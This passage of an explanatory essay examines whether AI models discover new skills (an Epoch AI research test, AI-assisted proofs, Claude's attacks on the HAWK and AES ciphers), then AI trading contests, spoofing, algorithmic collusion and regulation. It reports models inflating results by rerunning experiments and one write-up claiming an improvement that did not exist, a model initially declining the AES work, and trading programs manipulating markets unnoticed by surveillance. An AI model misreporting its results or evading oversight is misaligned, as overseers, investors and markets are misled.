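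A model might also reconstruct information that was filtered out of its training data. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on examples that each gave a small clue to a hidden fact. In one of the five tasks, the examples gave only the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model could then say that the unnamed city was Paris and answer other questions about it, without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 was better at this than GPT-3.5, and training on the examples sometimes worked when putting them in a prompt did not.

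The method was unreliable, especially for smaller models and complicated facts. The researchers also built each set of examples around one hidden fact, whereas the clues left in a filtered collection of text would be scattered thinly through the rest of the text. Still, the experiment shows that a model can state a fact that appears in none of its examples.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reviews other experiments, which found that models can describe a behaviour they have been trained to show, even though the training examples demonstrate it without describing it. If this holds for trading, an exchange's supervisors could learn something by asking a model to describe its strategy, though it might not answer honestly.

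### A method published too late for the models to copy

Every language model's training text ends at some date, so researchers can also test a model without examples by asking it to invent something that people published after that date. For market manipulation, a model trained only on text from before electronic exchanges would be an interesting model to test, although pit traders were already bluffing with false orders.

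*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this kind by Epoch AI, a research group. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on a graphics chip, without internet access, and asked them to invent a better way to train a language model. It compared their results with those of a recent method invented by people, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It then ran the test on newer models whose training data probably included descriptions of this method.

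| Model | Had it seen the human method? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 15 per cent of the human method's gain, or 35 per cent on a generous reading |
| Claude Fable 5 | No | No improvement, though its write-up claimed one |
| Claude Fable 5 | Yes, in the prompt | Still short of the human result |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably, in training | Tried the method and abandoned it after several bad results |
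| GPT-6 Astra | Probably, in training | The best score, by partly rebuilding the method |

Sol's score fell from 35 to 15 per cent once Epoch AI accounted for how much Sol's method slowed training and excluded gains from outside the task. Even that small gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew, so the results for the models that hadn't seen the method fit the copying view well.

The models that had the answer also fell short, which complicates this reading. The task required a model to have an idea and then make it work, and making it work was evidently hard on its own, so a low score doesn't by itself show that a model is bad at discovery. The comparison is also demanding, because Epoch AI chose a human idea that had succeeded, and most ideas human researchers try fail.

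OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents were far better at monitoring training runs than at starting them. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), the OpenAI researchers who worked on the text-training stage of GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some of the researchers had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding assistant. One said that the main idea was his own but only worked well after the assistant suggested a change.

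*An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI system that was asked to make one program for graphics chips run faster and beat the best human versions by more than 15 per cent. The engineers who set the task called its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better".

### New mathematics

Mathematics gives better evidence of discovery, because a model can't copy the answer to a problem that no one has solved. In 2026, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He had asked how to arrange points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly the same distance apart, and thought he knew roughly the best arrangement. Mathematicians believed he was right, so copying their views would have misled the model, but it found a better arrangement.

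The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* objects that this doesn't show the new model is a leap beyond older ones, since a mathematician later got the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the result. The developers may have tried many Erdős problems until the model solved one. This is a reasonable objection to claims about how fast AI is improving, but it doesn't show that the result was copied from human examples.

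The most famous example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026 after working on it with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent groups confirmed it the next day. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao had expected any proof to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant parts of it. A rival proof written without AI became public only hours after Alpöge's, so Claude is very unlikely to have learned from it.

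It isn't yet clear how much of the proof is new. When mathematicians analyzed OpenAI's earlier proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, they found many familiar ideas that nobody had managed to combine. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told the Hindustan Times that at first glance the full proof looked completely different (*AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, 2026).

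International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He also credits Claude with choosing the length of one chain of steps in the argument, according to International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). The mathematical results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model can only repeat what people have shown it. They fit a weaker view, that models get their tools from people and sometimes use them to build things people haven't.

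### An attack that no one had published

For harmful skills, the weaker version is less reassuring than it may sound. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, and was a candidate for an American standard designed to withstand quantum computers. It had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack on it in 60 hours, for about $100,000.

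HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could find a certain kind of symmetry in such a lattice could attack the scheme, but they didn't know whether HAWK's lattice had one that an attacker could find. Copies of Claude read the published research, ran experiments and exchanged messages. One copy dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, but another made it work. The person in charge wasn't a lattice expert and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

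The attack reduced the expected work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break.

The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) that the attack applies well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before, without fundamentally new mathematics. But for HAWK's users, it would have made no difference whether the attacker had invented the tools or only combined them. Removing every published attack on HAWK from the training text wouldn't have prevented this one, because it wasn't among them.

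Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in AES, the most widely used encryption method of its kind. At first, the model wouldn't work on the problem because it thought nobody could improve on existing attacks, a conclusion that a reader of the published research might well reach. It needed several messages urging it to look for something new, and three days after the last one, it found the main idea for a better attack on a weakened version of AES. A model that copies human opinions may therefore underestimate what it can do, and testers who ask only once may miss an ability.

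Anthropic adds that a year earlier, language models couldn't break even the most basic ciphers. This is some evidence that a general AI could acquire a harmful skill quickly. But the model was trained on a large published literature on breaking ciphers, and could check its own work.

### Markets don't mark the answers

Claude could test the HAWK attack by running it and seeing whether it recovered the secret key. Checking a proof in Lean gives a similarly clear result. The AES attack would take far too long to run. Claude found the method in about a week, but two people needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was right. Green thinks checking is now the bottleneck, because models produce even more results that look right than results that are right. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a study of two research projects, similarly concludes that agents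 do well when they can easily verify success and badly on open-ended questions.

Luck also moves the balance of a brokerage account, so the balance is a less clear measure of success than it seems. Suppose a spoofing method earns $60 per attempt on average, and the results typically vary by $300 either way. The learner needs about 100 attempts to be fairly sure that the method works, because that many attempts reduce the typical effect of chance on the average to about $30. At Coscia's pace, 100 attempts take one minute. Now suppose a pump and dump earns $10,000 on average, and the results vary by $50,000. The learner again needs about 100 attempts, which will take nearly two years if each one takes a week.

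A learner can also fool itself by trying many methods and keeping the luckiest. If ten trading methods are all useless and their monthly results typically vary by $5,000 either way, the best of the ten will show a profit of about $7,700 on average. Both models in Epoch AI's first test did something similar, repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate their results. A model that chose a trading strategy this way would probably lose money using it.

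HAWK also stayed the same during the 60 hours Claude worked on it, but traders adapt. The fund that lost $105 to the spoof would lose $10,500 in that minute of attempts. If its staff switched the program off that afternoon, the learner could no longer use what it had learned about it.

The ability models have shown in mathematics should therefore help most with the parts of manipulation that they can calculate or test quickly, such as the size and timing of false orders. It should help least with a pump and dump based on rumours, where attempts are slow and the outcome depends on what excites investors. But human text is most useful to a model there, since people have written at length about financial manias and frauds. Removing that text would probably hinder a rumour-based pump and dump more than it would hinder spoofing, which a model can practise. Even without it, a model that had read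 ordinary advertisements would know a fair amount about making people want to buy things.

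## AI trading in real markets

Simulations show what trading programs can learn, but not what programs on real exchanges are doing. Outsiders can't easily find out, because exchanges don't name traders in their public records, and trading firms keep their software secret. Market supervisors can trace an order to an account, but the account doesn't show whether a person, a fixed rule or a learning program chose the order.

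The evidence on AI trading in real markets is mostly indirect. It comes from contests whose organisers know which model placed each order, price changes at times when firms probably installed new software, and surveys in which firms describe their own use of AI.

### Language models in trading contests

The start-up Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies in its Alpha Arena contest from 18 October to 3 November 2025. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok and GPT-5 each lost between 42 and 59 per cent of their money.

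Nof1 also entered eight models in four two-week contests in US technology shares. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that 6 of the 32 results were profitable and that the models together lost about a third of their money. The best result came from Grok 4.20, which traded 158 times, while Qwen traded 1,418 times under the same instructions. If each of Qwen's trades had cost 50 cents, trading costs would have used up $709, or 7 per cent of its account.

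Other tests had better results. In HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026), ten models traded mainly currencies at live prices for six weeks, with results from a 9.9 per cent gain to a 15.1 per cent loss. In *When Agents Trade* (2025), agents trading live often beat buying and holding, but the results varied a lot. One agent gained 3.8 per cent on a drug company's shares when it ran on GPT-4.1 and lost 6.9 per cent when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4. In *StockBench* (2025), most models beat buying and holding over four months, but buying and holding returned only 0.4 per cent.

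Unlike live contests, tests on past prices can be repeated, but the model may have seen the outcomes in training. Jackson Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for always guessing the more common direction.

Wang therefore hid the companies' names and the dates in many of the runs, and showed each headline only after its publication time. Six small and mid-size models traded the shares of 56 large US companies, making decisions every fifth trading day. The table gives their average returns in the runs with hidden names.

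| | 2020 crash and rebound | 2022 falling market | January to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +0.9% | −3.7% | +7.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +13.7% | −8.4% | +6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +16.9% | −5.3% | +7.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +25.4% | +0.4% | +8.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +7.4% | +1.4% | +2.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +10.6% | −1.6% | −0.6% |
| Simple trend-following rule | +67.4% | −5.9% | +19.0% |
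| Fund that tracks the S&P 500 | +17.2% | −18.6% | +12.1% |

No model matched the index fund in 2026, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat it in 2020. All six beat the fund in 2022, but mainly because they kept more than half their money in cash, which takes no insight into shares. In the 2020 crash, they cut their shareholdings from 69 per cent of their money at the market's peak to 14 per cent at its lowest point, and so missed much of the recovery.

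### Telling skill from luck

A trader can make money without any skill at choosing shares when the whole market rises. Wang estimated how much of each return came from the market as a whole and from broad groups of shares, such as fast-growing companies or recent winners. The rest, called *alpha*, might reflect skill. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and the average was −2.3 per cent a year. The models' trades did about as well as trades in randomly chosen shares from the same industry.

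*AI cannot pick stocks*, in the newsletter klementoninvesting, describes a similar test on Chinese shares by researchers at Tsinghua University. Qwen 3.6 Plus returned 85.3 per cent, compared with 36.9 per cent for the market index, but had a negative alpha. Of the ten models tested, only Claude Opus 4.7 had a positive alpha, at 0.2 per cent.

A single run is weak evidence of a model's trading skill. In Wang's test, two runs of the same model that differed only in a random starting number ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. After a year of trading, the estimate of one run's alpha was typically uncertain by about 7.2 points. If a model beat the market by 5 points a year, a tester would need more than eight years of results to be fairly sure it wasn't luck, because the uncertainty shrinks only with the square root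 of time (7.2 / √8.3 = 2.5, half of 5).

A two-week contest can't show that a model has trading skill, and losing one is weak evidence that it lacks it. In the first Alpha Arena season, DeepSeek was up more than $13,000 at one point but finished with a profit of $489. ThinkAdvisor mentions a blogger who tracked 11 contests. Each had at least one profitable model, as one would expect from luck, but the median model made money in only two.

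Better reporting could make these tests more informative. In *Agentic Trading*, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) reviewed 80 studies of trading agents and found that only 47 reported their assumptions about transaction costs.

General ability hasn't predicted trading results well so far. *LiveTradeBench* (2025), a 50-day live test, found that high scores on general benchmarks didn't necessarily lead to better trading, and that success in one kind of market didn't carry over to another. HKU Business School likewise found that the best models at reasoning and coding weren't necessarily the best traders. These results are evidence against the claim that a general AI has specialised financial skills from the start. However, these tests didn't include the strongest models available in late 2026, which may do better.

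### What the contests leave out

The contests tested honest trading, and a model that trades badly could still be able to manipulate a market. If $10 billion of a company's shares change hands in a day, $10,000 is about what trades in a fortieth of a second, far too little to influence the price. In Wang's replays, orders could not change later prices at all.

The models Wang tested didn't choose shares well, but they followed rules reliably, which is more worrying for manipulation. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30 per cent of its money in cash in uncertain or worsening markets, it cut the proportion it held in stocks in all six comparisons, by an average of 30 percentage points. A model that can't invent a profitable strategy might still carry out a manipulative one that a customer describes. It would probably have to write a fast program to do the trading, since a spoofer may need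 to cancel an order within a fraction of a second.

Public contests may also miss the best AI traders. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote on his blog that no AI trading bot he tracked had shown a lasting edge, but that anyone with a working strategy would keep quiet about it. He thinks the models are held back because their training text lacks the practical techniques that trading firms keep secret. His explanation fits the view that models get their skills mainly by copying. Manipulation may be easier to copy than honest trading, because courts publish detailed accounts of how people did it.

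### Paper agents

Cryptocurrency trades are easier to inspect than stock trades because anyone can look up an account's trades on a public blockchain. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) uses these records to study projects that claim to invest with AI agents. Of ten prominent projects, only three actively traded pooled money. The others gave advice, simulated trades or followed passive strategies.

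Four of the ten had public accounts, but the researchers couldn't tell whether a program or a person had started each trade. Developers of one popular framework for building agents told them that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight. The other framework's team said few agents on its platform were advanced enough to execute trades by themselves.

People usually invested in these projects by buying a token, a digital coin whose price depends on what other buyers will pay for it. The price often had little to do with the agent's trading. At their peak, the tokens of a project called Axelrod were worth $22.7 million in total, while its agent never managed more than $2,244.

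Yu and colleagues then examined 11 projects on the Solana blockchain. By the end of February 2026, the projects' own accounts had a net gain of $34.3 million, while the 925,323 accounts that had held their tokens had a net loss of $191.7 million. About 62 per cent of the token holders had lost money. The top 1 per cent of winners made $1.81 billion, which was 81.4 per cent of all gains. These figures are approximate because the researchers inferred purchases from daily balances and couldn't distinguish them from gifts or transfers.

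The pattern resembles a pump and dump, but Yu and colleagues attribute the price rises to excitement about AI rather than explicit coordination between traders. They describe the result as typical of an immature market and don't accuse the projects of engineering the losses. Two of the three researchers work for Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, which may incline them to a generous reading. Either way, the AI contributed mainly as the news that excited traders, and there is no sign that the agents devised the scheme.

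The study identifies a type of market where an AI could manipulate prices with little money. Many of the agents held tokens so thinly traded that their own orders moved the price. An agent trained on its profits might learn this, much as Mizuta's program did in simulation.

### German petrol stations

The best field evidence that programs learn to limit competition comes from outside finance. In a 2020 working paper, Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied petrol stations in Germany, where AI pricing software became widely available in 2017.

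The economists didn't know which stations had bought the pricing software. They treated stations as likely adopters if their pricing suddenly changed, for example if they began to adjust prices more often and respond to rivals more quickly. A station might buy the software because its profits are already changing, so the economists also used the decisions of each brand's headquarters to estimate the effect of the software itself.

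| Stations in the local market | Estimated effect on profit margins |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts the software | No increase |
| Two stations, one of which adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both of which adopt | 28 per cent increase |
| All adopting stations with competitors | 9 per cent increase |

If two rival stations each had a margin of 8 cents per litre, a 28 per cent increase would raise it to about 10.2 cents. Software that forecast demand better should also have helped stations with no local rivals, so the pattern suggests that the gain came from weaker competition. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, as one would expect if the programs needed time to learn not to undercut each other.

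The economists couldn't inspect the programs, so other explanations remain possible. The stations' owners might have changed the software's settings after a year, or rival stations might have bought software from the same supplier. Petrol is also a much easier market for collusion than shares. German stations have to report their prices as they change, so a program can immediately detect when a rival undercuts it. Dou and colleagues' programs could observe only the market price.

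### How manipulation by an AI could go unnoticed

In a speech on AI in finance, discussed below, Breeden warns of what trading agents could do and gives no example of one manipulating a real market. But there are several reasons a real case might not become public.

An exchange's surveillance software looks for known patterns, such as a spoofer's repeated cancellations, but honest dealers also cancel most of their orders because they must constantly update their prices. A program that discovered an unfamiliar kind of manipulation could avoid the known patterns without trying to. Collusion would be even harder to spot, since a program that holds back looks like a cautious trader and there are no messages for investigators to find.

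Supervisors who detect manipulation may not learn that a program invented it. They would see the orders, but the firm would have to explain how its software chose them. The firm might not know, or it might find it easier to stop the program and settle than to explain in public that it had lost control of its trading. A dishonest trader could also blame an AI for his own scheme, and investigators would need good records to prove otherwise.

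### Whose intent?

US law is also hard to apply to a program that discovers spoofing, because it often depends on the trader's intent. The 2010 law that applies to futures defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer ...". Under the futures regulator's guidance, recklessness isn't enough. Prosecutors charge spoofing in shares under broader rules against fraud and manipulation, which also usually require some proof of the trader's state of mind.

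In Coscia's case, prosecutors could show intent because the programmer testified about what Coscia had asked for. But a firm could train a program like Byrd's on profit, see good results in a simulation and connect it to an exchange. The program might then place large bids and cancel them because those actions have high values in its table. Nobody at the firm would have asked for decoy orders or known about them. The firm may have been careless, but it would be hard to say who intended to cancel the bids.

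Joseph Hall (2026) writes in the legal news service Law360 that securities law often assumes an identifiable human who made a decision, formed an intent and stayed in control of what followed. This assumption is less of a problem if the firm finds out what its program is doing. A manager who receives a warning from the exchange about the cancelled bids but keeps the program running because it makes money comes much closer to intending them.

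Language models complicate the question of intent because many of them write out their reasoning. If an agent wrote that it would place a bid, wait for the price to rise and then cancel, a court would have what looks much like a statement of intent. But the agent isn't a legal person, and its written reasoning might not match what caused its actions. The record would still help show what the firm could have known by reading it.

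One remedy is to judge orders by their effect. Civil market abuse rules in Britain and the European Union already do this to some extent, covering orders that give, or are likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, whether or not anyone meant to mislead. But it is hard to tell a decoy from an order that a trader placed honestly and then cancelled when the news changed.

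Another safeguard is to hold a named person responsible for what a program does. In May 2024 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England committee that watches for threats to the financial system, warned that trading programs might collude in ways that evade detection. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports his warning that heads of trading would be held responsible if anything went wrong. This gives managers a strong reason to test a program for manipulation before using it, though they can only test for the kinds of manipulation they think of.

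The British conduct regulator, the FCA, isn't yet asking for new powers over AI. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), it will extend its existing rules on reporting major incidents to serious AI failures and near misses. That could expose cases that firms would rather settle quietly, but only if they recognise them as failures, which they may not do when a program is profitable and nobody has complained about it.

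Yu and colleagues propose that investment agents should let outsiders check whether a program or a person started each trade. This would help investigators identify who or what was behind a scheme and make it harder for a person to hide behind an AI.

### What supervisors and traders expect

In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that the rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". In the published speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), she says it is unrealistic to rely on a human to approve everything an agent does. She raises the possibility of a market-wide kill switch that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She also asks whether agents' goals could include public policy objectives as well as profit.

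A kill switch would do little against a spoofer that takes $60 at a time, because such a spoofer causes no visible collapse. Byrd's approach was closer to changing the agents' goals. He discounted profits from spoofing, which helped but didn't fully protect the other traders.

Breeden warns that many AI trading agents may react to the same event in the same way, though her most immediate worry is AI's growing skill at cyberattacks. If a hundred funds run agents built on the same language model, one alarming headline could lead them all to sell at once. This *herding* could cause a crash even if no agent is skilled at manipulation or trying to mislead anyone.

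The Bank is studying it with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. In their simulation, BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), language model agents manage portfolios in an artificial market. According to the project outline, the researchers will compare the agents with traders that follow fixed rules, look for what makes agents act alike, and try ways of changing their behaviour. The project could show whether agents trained on similar text trade similarly, but it isn't mainly a test of whether they manipulate prices.

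Bank of England officials have become more concerned over time. According to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, Jonathan Hall told members of parliament in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that by November 2026 he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, make markets more volatile and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers.

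Financial firms seem to be giving AI agents little freedom so far. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports an October survey of British financial firms by the Bank and the FCA. About 80 per cent used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46 per cent had agents that could act within set limits, and 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy. Only 105 firms gave detailed answers, so 2 per cent is about two firms. The survey covered agents used for any purpose, not only trading, and Breeden says that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research.

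St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that many traders expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. They have an interest in believing this, but they are also well placed to know how cautious their employers are. Their reasons concern whether firms will trust agents with money, and are little evidence of what an agent could learn to do with it. They also don't apply to private customers, who can hand their brokerage accounts over to an AI without anyone's permission.
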